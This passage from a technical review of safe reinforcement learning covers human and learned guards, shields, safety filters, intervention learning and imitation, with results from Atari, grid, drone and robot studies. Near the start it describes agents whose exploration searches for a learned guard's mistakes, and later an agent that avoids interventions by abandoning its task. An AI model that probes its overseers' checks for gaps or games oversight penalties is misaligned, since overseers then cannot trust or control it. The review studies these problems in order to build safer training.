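This is a serious weakness in any guard that learns from examples. If breaking the rule earns reward, ordinary exploration becomes a search for the guard's mistakes, and a good score on held-out frames is weak evidence that the guard will withstand that search. In a harder test, however, the Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe by agents with other designs, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

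### Why a penalty alone was not enough

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the agent still needs blocking after a safe start. At first, a person blocked every catastrophe. Afterwards, the agent still received a penalty for each catastrophic action, but nothing stopped the action. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worth it. The agent had far fewer catastrophes than one with no oversight, but its catastrophe rate never reached zero in any of the games.

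To find the reason, the researchers counted how often the Pong agent with a Blocker still attempted the forbidden move. They varied whether the agent sampled its actions from its policy, as usual, or always took the most probable one, and whether its learning was on or off.

| Attempted catastrophes per 100 episodes | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sampled at random | 1.2 | 0.3 |
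| Most probable action only | 7.9 | 0 |

Removing random choices made attempts more frequent, so those choices were not the main cause. Attempts fell only when learning stopped. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old lesson as it adjusts to new data. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen no longer sees what happens there, while every update from ordinary play can change the weights that store the lesson. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to the catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

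The penalised agent had to cause a catastrophe occasionally to relearn how to avoid one. The Blocker does not have this problem because its weights stay fixed. These results come from one algorithm in one simple game, though, and the Space Invaders comparison was less fair because that learner capped all penalties at −1.

### What the person's time costs

The overseer's time follows from a simple formula:

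time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts, so the person had to work for about 4.4 hours.

Oversight took so little time only because the untrained agent tried to enter the forbidden zone so often. After 200,000 frames, it had learned to avoid the zone, and attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days if training had started with an agent that careful. A better-behaved agent takes longer to oversee because the person spends nearly all the time waiting for an attempt.

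The agent can also avoid the situations that the Blocker needs examples of. In Space Invaders, the agent stayed to the left of the left barrier for many episodes after the person blocked it from shooting that barrier. The researchers estimated that collecting examples from the other barriers would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right.

An agent may reach some dangers only after long training. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms with ledges to fall from, an agent of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing it would take a person a year or more. At the speed of the Pong overseer, it would take about two and a half years without a break. The researchers concluded that the method would not scale in its existing form, and suggested seeking out catastrophes early,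 learning from fewer examples, and calling the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar or dangerous states.

### Training wheels

A person who cannot describe every danger may still have ways to catch the learner in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) compares this with teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The parent first fits training wheels, then runs alongside ready to catch the child, and finally relies on knee and elbow guards. Any of these would keep the child safe throughout, but training wheels eventually get in the way of learning to balance, so the parent has to decide which to use at each stage. The parent can decide this well without being able to ride a bicycle.

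In their method, a program called the teacher has a fixed set of reset controllers. Each has a set of trigger states and a rule for where to put the learner, or student, when it enters one. If the trigger states completely surround the unsafe states, the student can't reach danger in a single step without being caught first. The student must maximise reward while keeping two expected numbers low, its visits to unsafe states (at most κᵢ) and its rescues (at most τᵢ). If the original task allows at most κ visits to unsafe states, the student's policy will still comply without the teacher as long as

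τᵢ + κᵢ ≤ κ

To see why, suppose that a policy needs 0.1 rescues per episode on average and otherwise never fails. Without the teacher, it can fail only after entering a state from which the teacher would have rescued it, which happens in at most 10% of episodes. The limit on rescues keeps the student from relying on the teacher permanently, but only if the student learns to meet that limit.

The teacher improves its choice of controllers over several rounds, each with a new student. A curriculum consists of a sequence of controllers and two thresholds for each switch between them. The teacher switches once the student's average reward is above one threshold and its violations are below the other. A curriculum with two switches is therefore described by seven numbers. The teacher first trains ten students with randomly chosen numbers and records how well each one ends up doing. It then fits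 a Gaussian process, the kind of model SafeOpt uses, to predict how well untried curricula would work, and uses these predictions to choose curricula for 20 more students.

### Two tests of the learned curriculum

In the first test, Frozen Lake, the student crosses a 10-by-10 grid with dangerous water on some tiles. It moves as intended 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise. Two of the three controllers are soft resets, which return the student to its previous position when it comes within one or two tiles of the water. The third is a hard reset, which sends it back to the start from one tile away. After the search, Turchetta and colleagues trained ten new students with each method and tested them without a teacher. The table gives averages over three repetitions of the whole procedure.

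| Training | Reached the goal in the test | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned curriculum | 96% | 0 |
| Soft reset at one tile only | 85% | 0 |
| Soft reset at two tiles only | 83% | 0 |
| Hard reset only | 0% | 0 |
| Earlier curriculum method, starting afresh with each student | 57% | 0 |
| No teacher | 77% | 3,076 |

The learned curriculum began with a soft reset and switched to the hard one. Under the hard reset alone, students went back to the start so often that they never found the goal. Soft resets let them find it, but also let them recover from mistakes that would end an episode in real use. Switching to the hard reset once students knew the way could correct this. All five teachers prevented every failure in training, but only one produced students that clearly beat those trained without a teacher, so the order of practice mattered as well as its safety.

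The second test was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land on a flat pad amid rough terrain it cannot sense. The "narrow" controller keeps the craft in a steep funnel above the pad, and the "wide" one lets it drift further sideways. Both steady the craft after a rescue. The learned curriculum, which used narrow first and then wide, produced 89% successful landings, compared with 79% for wide alone and 73% for narrow alone. Students without a teacher also landed successfully 89% of the time, but they failed about 1,251 times during training, compared with 1.7 times under the learned curriculum.

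The same curriculum also worked for students with noisy sensors or a smaller network. They failed two or three times in training instead of more than a thousand, and their success rates were two or three percentage points below those of students without a teacher. The curriculum found in the search with 30 students can therefore help more than one kind of later student.

These numbers don't include all the possible accidents or the engineering work. In the experiments, the program scored each finished student in the original environment without protection, so the search for a curriculum could itself cause accidents. In principle, the teacher can instead test each student under a controller that keeps it safe. Someone also has to build the reset controllers and check that their triggers surround every danger. Aircraft have systems that prevent stalls, but many machines have nothing as reliable.

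A teacher can also adjust one threshold instead of choosing among controllers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, do this for simulated lane changes. The teacher here is a driving policy trained beforehand on a simpler road. The cost measures how far the gap to another car falls short of 1.2 seconds of driving. At 25 metres per second, that is 30 metres, so a gap of 24 metres costs 0.2. When the cost exceeds a threshold τ, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. After every 4,000 steps,

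new τ = τ + 0.5 · (target intervention rate − recent intervention rate)

within fixed bounds. With a target of 10% and a recent rate of 4%, for example, τ rises by 0.03, and the student gets a little more freedom. Compared with PPO-Lagrangian, the method reduced the crash rate by 75% and raised average speed by 6.9%. But the teacher takes over only after the gap has become too small, and Huang and colleagues claim no strict guarantee.

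### From video games to robot arms

By 2026, researchers were using learned guards on physical robots, which usually begin with a policy trained on demonstrations. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) relies on collecting failures deliberately, as the Atari study suggested. Before the robot practises, the researchers record examples of failure, such as pushing a fragile object into a wall, and examples of escaping from a near-failure. A neural network learns to predict failures a few steps ahead, and a separate policy learns to recover. During practice, the recovery policy replaces any action whose predicted risk is too high. The predictor and the recovery policy both stay fixed during practice, as the Blocker did. Across three tasks on a real arm, this method reduced failures that needed a person's help by 73.1% on average.

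Danger is only one reason to step in, however. A robot arm often gets stuck without being at risk of breaking anything, and an operator has to free it again and again. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built a guard for that problem. It estimates how close the robot is to completing the task, as a value V, and calculates

risk = (1 − V) × the sum of recent shortfalls in progress

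A shortfall is how much less V rose than expected in one step, and older shortfalls count for less. The guard therefore steps in after a long stall but not after a brief setback while the robot adjusts its grip. To rescue the robot, the guard looks up a similar situation from past interventions and steers towards a promising state that the robot reached afterwards.

On five tasks, humans controlled 14.6% of steps with this method, compared with 34.3% with HIL-SERL, a leading method in which an operator makes all the corrections. Success rose from 81% to 88%, a difference of only seven out of 100 test episodes. When Deng and colleagues instead tried failure prediction in the style of Li's group, human control fell only to 24.6%. Most of the operator's work in these tasks evidently went into dealing with stalls.

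*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lets the guard keep learning along with the robot. A scheduler chooses among the robot's own policy, a controller that steers back to a recorded successful path, and a program that plans the task from ready-made movements. It learns from the results which choice works best, with a small penalty for using help. Early on, help works so much better that the scheduler might never choose the robot's own policy, even as that policy improves. To prevent this, the method regularly reserves a period in which the robot must act alone. The period grows after several good performances and shrinks after unsafe ones. This resembles the training-wheels curriculum, but the scheduler learns from the one robot it is helping and needs no earlier students.

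Human control fell to 0.77% of steps, and the average success rate was 89.7%. The corresponding figures for HIL-SERL were 54.03% and 83.7%. In a ring-moving task, the robot's own policy controlled it 36% of the time at first and 91% at the end. By then, it succeeded 88% of the time on its own.

That saves operators a great deal of time, but some form of assistance still controlled 56% of all training steps. In the two tasks where Lin and colleagues removed the planning program, final success fell to zero. At least some of the effort once spent watching the agent now goes into supplying a program that can already do much of the task. The automated helpers handled routine corrections, but people still had to take over when the policy entered unsafe states, mostly early in training when it was inexperienced.

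### What an intervention tells the learner

A learned guard that copies people also has to learn what makes them step in. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise a simulated robot in three tasks. People stepped in when progress had levelled off or reversed over the preceding steps, even though the robot's proposed actions were hardly worse than at other moments. A guard like the Blocker, which judges one state and one action at a time, would miss this pattern. That limitation didn't matter in the Atari games, where the overseers were looking for immediate catastrophes.

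People's corrections were often poor, too. The robot's final policy usually chose better actions than its supervisors had in the same states, sometimes because it had learned another way to do the task, such as grasping from the other side. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat corrections as hints about what to try. The learner gets a bonus for the person's actions, and the bonus matters less as interventions become rare.

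The bonus must not spread to earlier steps. Reinforcement learning normally gives credit to the actions that led to a reward, so a bonus for being rescued would also encourage the actions that made the rescue necessary. To avoid this, the method keeps two estimates of value. The first guides the policy and includes the bonus for the current step, but it takes its estimate of future value from the second, which excludes all bonuses. Robots trained this way had success rates 10–50% higher than those trained with competing methods.

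An intervention penalty has the opposite problem if the learner has no other reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) uses the example of a lunar lander whose supervisor presses an emergency stop whenever the lander descends too fast near the ground. An agent that tries only to avoid interventions learns to stay away from the ground altogether. Like the agent that never leaves the riverbank, it avoids every penalty but fails at its task.

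How much this matters depends on how much the agent can learn from the interventions. Avoiding them is the same as doing the task if the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, but almost any behaviour avoids intervention if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state. To address this, Pronovost and colleagues start with an imperfect policy that encodes some knowledge of the task, and penalize the agent for departing from it as well as for each intervention. Their lander then learned to land. The Atari agents did not face this problem in the same form, because they still earned points for playing.

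### Knowing when to ask

In all these methods, someone or something else decides when to step in. The agent could instead ask for help whenever it meets something unfamiliar, which would let the person rest in between. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. The exception is when the agent could learn the mentor's way of acting if mistakes were harmless.

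*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extended this exception to agents that must also earn reward. In its example, an agent has two buttons, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent can't tell which is which, and it gets only one try. With a mentor, an agent can do almost as well as the mentor in the long run while asking less and less often, even if it starts with no knowledge and can never return to the start. For this to work, what the agent learns in one state must carry over to similar states, and it must be able to measure how similar two states are.

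"In the long run" can be very long. If n numbers describe a state, the bound on how far the agent falls short of its mentor, averaged over T steps, shrinks roughly as

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps with one number and about four million times as many with ten. This is a worst case, and a real agent may learn much faster. But a camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the theorem is of little use in deciding when a robot that learns from images no longer needs its mentor.

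## What has the agent learned when the guard is removed?

A guard can prevent every accident in training and leave the agent no better at avoiding accidents on its own. The trainer may not notice, because a policy that has learned the rule and a policy that relies on the guard look equally safe while the guard is active. Researchers check by testing the policy with the guard switched off. In these tests, some agents did worse than agents that had never had a guard, while others stayed almost as safe as they had been with it.

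### Why a blocked action looks harmless

The water-tank agent had no reason to stop proposing a blocked action, because it received the reward for the action that replaced it. A safety filter can have the same effect. If the robot is half a metre from the pillar and the filter limits its approach to 0.5 m/s, proposals of 0.6, 1 and 2 m/s all earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). Many algorithms shift the policy towards actions with a higher estimated value, but here an accurate estimate is the same for every speed above 0.5 m/s, so it doesn't shift the policy towards slower proposals.

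Markgraf and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated quadrotor in a single fixed state. The policy reached the best safe action after 50 updates without a filter, but settled on an unsafe action when the filter was used. The filter's corrected version of that action was not the best one available either. The problem is not inevitable, because errors in real value estimates can keep them from being perfectly flat, which may still push the policy in a useful direction.

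The usual remedy is an intervention penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w · ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

With w = 1, proposing 0.6, 1 or 2 m/s incurs a penalty of 0.01, 0.25 or 2.25, so the agent now has a reason to propose a slower approach. However, Markgraf and colleagues found that a large w could significantly lower performance in a pendulum task.

A shield that gives the agent a list of allowed actions has the same drawback. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) warn that a forbidden action may look safe to an agent that has never received a negative reward for it.

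### A filter, a safety reward, or both

In CBF-RL, Yang and colleagues combine their training filter with a safety reward, which is zero for a safe proposal and negative for an unsafe one:

safety reward = min(rate of change of h + α · h, 0) + exp(−‖proposed action − filtered action‖² / σ²) − 1

Here h is again the distance to the obstacle. The first term measures how far the proposal falls short of the filter's safety condition. The remaining part measures how much the filter changed the proposal, and it never drops below −1.

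Suppose α is 1 per second and the robot proposes to approach the pillar at 1 m/s. The first term is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The filter changes the velocity by 0.5 m/s, so with σ = 0.5 the rest comes to about −0.63. Yang and colleagues multiply the total by 100 in their navigation task, so this proposal would lose the robot about 113 points, while a step of progress towards the goal earns at most 20.

They trained agents to cross a flat area with randomly placed obstacles and tested each agent in 1,000 random layouts. The table shows how often each one reached its goal.

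| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent trained with only the filter seemed excellent until the filter was removed. It then did worse than the agent trained without any help, presumably because the unprotected agent had experienced collisions.

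Most of what the agent retained without the filter came from the safety reward. The agent trained with both the filter and the reward succeeded in only eight more layouts than the one trained with the reward alone, too small a difference to attribute to the filter. The filter did prevent violations during training and speed up learning. It may also have made the policy more robust. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the agent trained with both succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with the reward alone.

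Even for the best result, failures rose from 1% to 7.3% without the filter. That may be acceptable for a limit on average cost, but it is a large change for a hard constraint.

CBF-RL also worked on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. With no filter running, the robot walked around obstacles even when its operator's commands would have made it hit them, and it climbed steps 30 centimetres high. With a policy trained without the filter or the safety reward, the robot caught its feet on the high steps and stumbled. This comparison supports training with the filter and the reward together, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

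### When every route passes close to something

The safety reward worked less well when several robots moved together. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) had simulated robots cross from one side of a circle to the other, with obstacles in the middle. They trained the robots with CBF-RL's reward and a filter, but used a different learning algorithm from Yang and colleagues. In tests without the filter, a single robot collided in at most 4% of episodes, while three robots that controlled their own acceleration and crossed together had collisions in 23% to 67%.

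With three robots and four obstacles, at most about 12% of the robots reached their goals. The reward penalises a robot for approaching an obstacle or another robot too fast, and every route through a crowded crossing passes close to one or the other. A penalty that helps a lone robot learn to steer around a pillar can therefore discourage a group from crossing at all.

Gadipudi and colleagues propose a two-part alternative. First, the policy learns only from executed actions, after the filter has corrected them, so the algorithm never credits an unsafe proposal with a safe outcome. Second, the training program generates artificial situations in which robots are about to collide, uses the filter to compute what each robot should do, and trains the policy to copy those actions, a step called distillation. No robot has to enter those situations, so training remains free of collisions.

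The table shows the percentage of episodes with a collision after the filter was removed. All policies trained with three robots, and the last column shows their results with sixteen robots and no further training.

| Training behind the filter | Three robots | Sixteen robots |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 100% |
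| Soft actor-critic and distillation | 0% | 13% |
| Executed actions and distillation | 0% | 7% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2% |

The second row suggests that action aliasing caused most of the collisions among three robots. With sixteen robots, learning from executed actions was not enough, because the filter had kept the robots out of crowded near-collisions and the training data contained no examples of how to escape from one. Distillation supplied those examples. Distillation alone was the safest method with sixteen robots, but only 92.6% of them reached their goals, compared with 99.6% when the policy also learned from reward.

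Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small errors do not build up over time if the robots control their velocity directly. If the policy falls short of the filter's condition by at most ν at every step, h never drops below −ν/α. With α = 1 per second and ν = 0.05 m/s, the robot enters its safety margin by at most 5 centimetres. A trainer can measure this shortfall without running the filter, but the guarantee holds only if the shortfall stays within the measured bound when the robot is in use.

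In tests with up to five real quadrotors and no filter, every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

### A shield that explains what it blocks

Könighofer and colleagues tried a simpler way to pass the guard's information to the agent. In their two-player version of Snake, a player wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. Their shield estimates the risk of a collision at each crossing and blocks corridors where the risk is too high. An "informed" shield also gives the agent a reward of −100, as bad as losing a game, for every corridor it blocks, whether or not the agent would have chosen it.

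One agent's rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent, which meant getting close. The table gives its wins in 1,000 games after each kind of training. The strict shield blocks any move with a risk above 1%, and the permissive one blocks any above 50%. All the tests in the middle column used the strict shield.

| Training | Wins with a shield | Wins without a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
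| Strict shield, no penalty | 906 | 698 |
| Strict informed shield | 919 | 776 |
| Permissive informed shield | 925 | 741 |

How the agent had trained hardly mattered while a shield was in place, but once the shield was removed, the agent that had trained without one won most often. Ordinary shielded training led to 172 fewer wins than unshielded training. Training with the strict informed shield recovered 78 of those wins, so the penalties made up less than half the loss.

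Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the timing of the penalties may explain this. An unshielded agent gets its negative reward when it crashes. An informed shield penalises a move that might lead to a crash several steps later, so the agent finds it harder to connect the penalty with the danger. They saw a similar pattern in a more cautious agent that concentrated on apples. Agents trained without a shield collided least when tested without one. Training with the strict informed shield led to fewer collisions than ordinary shielding, but training with the permissive one did not.

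The unshielded agents learned by losing games, which does no harm in a simulator. Someone training a real machine might still prefer the agent that won 776 games, because it learned without crashing. But the results show that, at least in this game, penalizing an agent for blocked actions is a poor substitute for letting it see their consequences.

### Fading the shield out

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), agents that had a shield early in training still benefited from it after it was removed. They learned six grid tasks, such as reaching an exit without meeting a patrolling robot. They could observe only part of their surroundings, and useful rewards were rare.

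Carr and colleagues kept the shield fully active for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. At a probability of 0.9, the agent is free to choose a forbidden action in about one decision in ten, so it can experience the consequences while the shield still covers most of its decisions.

The table shows the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

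| Training | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

Agents that suddenly lost the shield violated the rule in 47% of their 4,000 unprotected episodes. That is better than the 63% for agents without a shield, but the agents that lost it had clearly come to rely on it. Fading the shield out nearly eliminated violations, both during and after learning.

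These results differ from those in Snake partly because the unshielded agents in these tasks rarely succeeded and so had little success to learn from. In one task, random moves led to the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with it. In another, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. In a third, the unshielded agent stayed in a corner that the patrolling robots could not reach and earned about −100, while the best policy earned 991. The shield let agents find the rewarding routes, which were still worth following after it was removed.

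Partial observation made Carr and colleagues' tasks much harder. When the agents could see everything, even the unshielded ones quickly learned the best policy. The Snake agents had the map and the positions of both snakes and all the apples, and they earned rewards along the way, so unshielded training was a much stronger baseline in Snake.

The tests also measured different things. Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield and tested the policy without further training, as Yang and colleagues did with their filter. Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning while the shield faded, so the agents had time to correct bad habits. The agents also kept another form of help, a program that used a model of the environment to work out where the agent might be. Because the two shield studies differ in all these respects, we can't tell from them which difference matters most.

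Fading the shield still let through 27 violations during learning, so a trainer with a hard constraint has to fade it in a simulator. Finishing the fade also doesn't guarantee that the agent will remember what it learned. The Pong agents trained behind a human overseer showed that a network can forget a danger it no longer encounters.

Chance also affects whether an agent comes to depend on its guard. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents with different guards, penalties and learning algorithms, using ten random seeds for each setting, and tested the agents with the guard on and off. They conclude that training with a guard always carries a risk of dependence. They also tried to replicate published studies and found that, in some, the guarded agents had easier starting positions or better-tuned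 settings. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

### Training with a guard that stays

A trainer who never intends to remove the guard can accept that the agent depends on it. The agent should then train with the guard it will have when deployed, because adding one later changes how the machine responds to the agent's decisions. An agent that has not trained with a guard may keep pushing against a limit while the guard keeps correcting it, which produces jerky motion known as chattering.

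*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested this on a simulated quadrotor. The drone had to follow a figure-eight path that extended slightly beyond its permitted area, so it could not follow the path perfectly without leaving that area. One group of policies trained with the filter, with a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction, and from starting positions where the filter could keep the drone safe. The highest possible return was 250.

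| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The best policy for permanent use with the filter was trained with a penalty weight of 1, and it was almost useless without the filter. Raising the weight to 10 made the policy much less dependent on the filter and only slightly reduced its return. At a weight of 100, the penalty began to interfere with the task.

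At weight 10, the average returns were equal with and without the filter, but without it the results varied much more from flight to flight and the drone still broke its limits. A higher penalty reduced these violations but didn't eliminate them. A trainer who looked only at the average return could wrongly conclude that the policy had learned the rule.

Training with the filter improved the final return only modestly. The best policy trained without it, which was penalized for actual violations, reached 210.3 when tested with the filter. But that policy broke the limits in 67% of training steps, compared with about 0.2% for policies trained with the filter. Policies that trained with the filter and started from safe positions needed a tenth as many steps as ordinary training to reach 80% of their final return, although filtering made each step about five times slower. On a real drone, the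 best policy trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375, and the best one trained without it scored 312.

Theory also supports keeping the guard. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) considers a perfect filter, one that prevents every violation and leaves every safe action unchanged. It shows that an agent that trains and operates with such a filter can converge to the best policy that obeys the rule, under the usual conditions for the learning algorithm. Real filters are imperfect, and the proof concerns what happens after unlimited learning.

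The separation is now used on complicated robots. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy through a filter, gives it no separate reward for safety, and keeps the filter on after training. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same approach in *Turning Safety into Competence* for a game between two four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's end of the field, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the players with that filter in place.

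Wu and colleagues' robots won 76.5% of simulated games, compared with 56% for the best competing method, and avoided violations in 90% of games. Adding the same filter to the competing policies only at test time made them safer by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter made a PPO-Lagrangian policy safer but cut its win rate from 63% to 49.5%. The robots trained with the filter had learned tactics that worked with its corrections, such as feints and sudden turns.

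A real robot then played ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender against a human. It reached the line in seven attacking rounds and held the human off until time ran out in seven defending rounds. Even with the filter running, it broke a safety rule in two attacking rounds and one defending round. An agent's dependence on a permanent filter can be harmless only where the filter is reliable.

The filter also has to run fast enough. Gadipudi and colleagues calculated that a joint filter for 20 robots takes 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available, and requires every robot's position and proposed action. Their learned policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and uses only what that robot can sense. Yang and colleagues removed their filter for a similar reason, since a humanoid has limited computing power and noisy sensors that make a filter harder to use.

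## Can demonstrations replace the dangerous first attempts?

An agent that starts by copying good behaviour needs a guard less often than one that starts at random. The trainer records what a demonstrator does in each situation. The demonstrator may be a person, a hand-written controller or a previously trained agent. A network then learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. It needs no reward or trial and error, and if the demonstrator followed the rule, the clone will usually follow it too.

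### How small errors grow

A clone learns only from the situations in its data. Suppose it copies a careful driver who never left the middle of the lane. If the clone drifts towards the verge, it has no example of how to steer back. It is then more likely to make another error, which takes it further from its data.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound on this growth that two of them had proved earlier. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the clone departs from the demonstrator's choice in situations the demonstrator meets. Then

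C(clone) ≤ C(demonstrator) + T²ε

T appears twice because there are T chances to make the first mistake, which can spoil every later step. Suppose the demonstrator never breaks the rule and the clone errs once in 1,000 decisions. If its errors did no further damage, the clone would break the rule an average of 0.1 times in a 100-step episode. The bound allows 10 violations. For a 1,000-step episode it allows 1,000, one for every step, so it guarantees nothing. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth.

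Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, lets the clone act, has the demonstrator label each situation the clone reached with the right action, and retrains the clone on all the data so far. The extra cost is then roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. With u = 5, that is 0.5 for the 100-step episode. But the clone has to reach the bad situations before the demonstrator can label them, which brings back some of the dangerous attempts. DAgger can reduce this risk by letting the demonstrator choose some of the actions in early rounds.

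The quadratic growth isn't inevitable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses clones trained with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a network for giving a low probability to the demonstrator's action. The number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to T if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and the clone uses one network for every step that can represent this behaviour. A task ten times as long then needs ten times as many demonstrations, rather than a hundred times as many.

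For robots, however, the problem can be worse than the old bound suggests. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the robot naturally settles after a disturbance. For example, a one-millimetre error that grows by 10% per step reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

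The proof uses two machines that look alike in the demonstrations but need different corrections. A controller that steadies one destabilises the other, and the demonstrations don't show which machine the clone is controlling. Doing nothing would keep both stable, but it would not copy the demonstrator. The result covers any method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth policy with no randomness, or with the same randomness in every state.

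This is a worst case. Foster and colleagues found that error did not grow with episode length when they trained a policy to imitate a simulated walking robot, even though the robot's actions are continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid their own worst case. In their simulations, errors grew less when the policy chose four or eight actions at a time before observing again, a technique called action chunking. It also helps if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations, including small departures from the ideal path, because flawless demonstrations may not teach the policy how to recover from mistakes.

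### A guide that plays the opening

Cloning alone also gives the agent no way to surpass its demonstrator. To do that it needs reward, and the trainer has to decide how to hand over control. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) let a fixed guide policy play the first h steps of each episode and the learner play the rest. h starts close to the length of the whole task, so the learner handles only the ending. Whenever the two policies together perform well enough, h is lowered, until the learner plays the whole episode.

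In the 12-turn binary tree, a beginner succeeds once in 4,096 attempts. If a guide that makes the correct left turn 90% of the time plays the first 11 turns and the beginner plays the last, they succeed in about 16% of attempts. The beginner can master the last turn, then the last two, and so on. Uchendu and colleagues prove a similar reduction from exponential to polynomial growth, provided the guide visits the situations that the best policy would visit, even if it chooses poor actions there.

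They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that learned from camera images. The arm had to lift any object from a table in one task and a particular object in a harder one. They cloned a guide from successful demonstrations, then allowed up to 100,000 steps of reward training. The table compares the clone, the handover method, and ordinary reward training with QT-Opt, a standard algorithm that also had the demonstrations in its data.

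| Demonstrations | Task | Clone | QT-Opt | QT-Opt with a guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Any object | 19% | 0% | 91% |
| 20 | Particular object | 5% | 29% | 54% |
| 2,000 | Any object | 40% | 92% | 93% |
| 2,000 | Particular object | 30% | 15% | 52% |

The guide helped most when demonstrations were scarce. With only 20 demonstrations, a guide that succeeded 19% of the time produced a learner that succeeded 91% of the time. Choosing h at random in each episode slowed learning at first but led to about the same final results. Starting from useful situations therefore seems to matter more than meeting them in a particular order.

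Uchendu and colleagues measured success but not violations, so their results don't show whether the handover is safe. Nothing in the method restrains the learner once it takes over, and in a task such as landing a rocket, an untrained policy can do the most damage at the end. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which adapts the method to that task, notes that changing h changes the situations from which the learner starts, which can undo what it has learned. A bad guide can also hold the learner back. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a guide that stands still in a maze, which teaches the learner nothing until the guide's share of the episode has shrunk.

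### A penalty that fades as the learner becomes safe

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, designed their handover with safety in mind. They first train a guide in a simulator or laboratory, where violations are acceptable. The guide doesn't know what the later task will be. It earns reward for moving as far as possible at each step while keeping its cost below the limit, so it learns to explore widely without getting into trouble. A new policy, the student, then learns the real task with a modified reward:

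task reward + λ · log π_guide(a|s)

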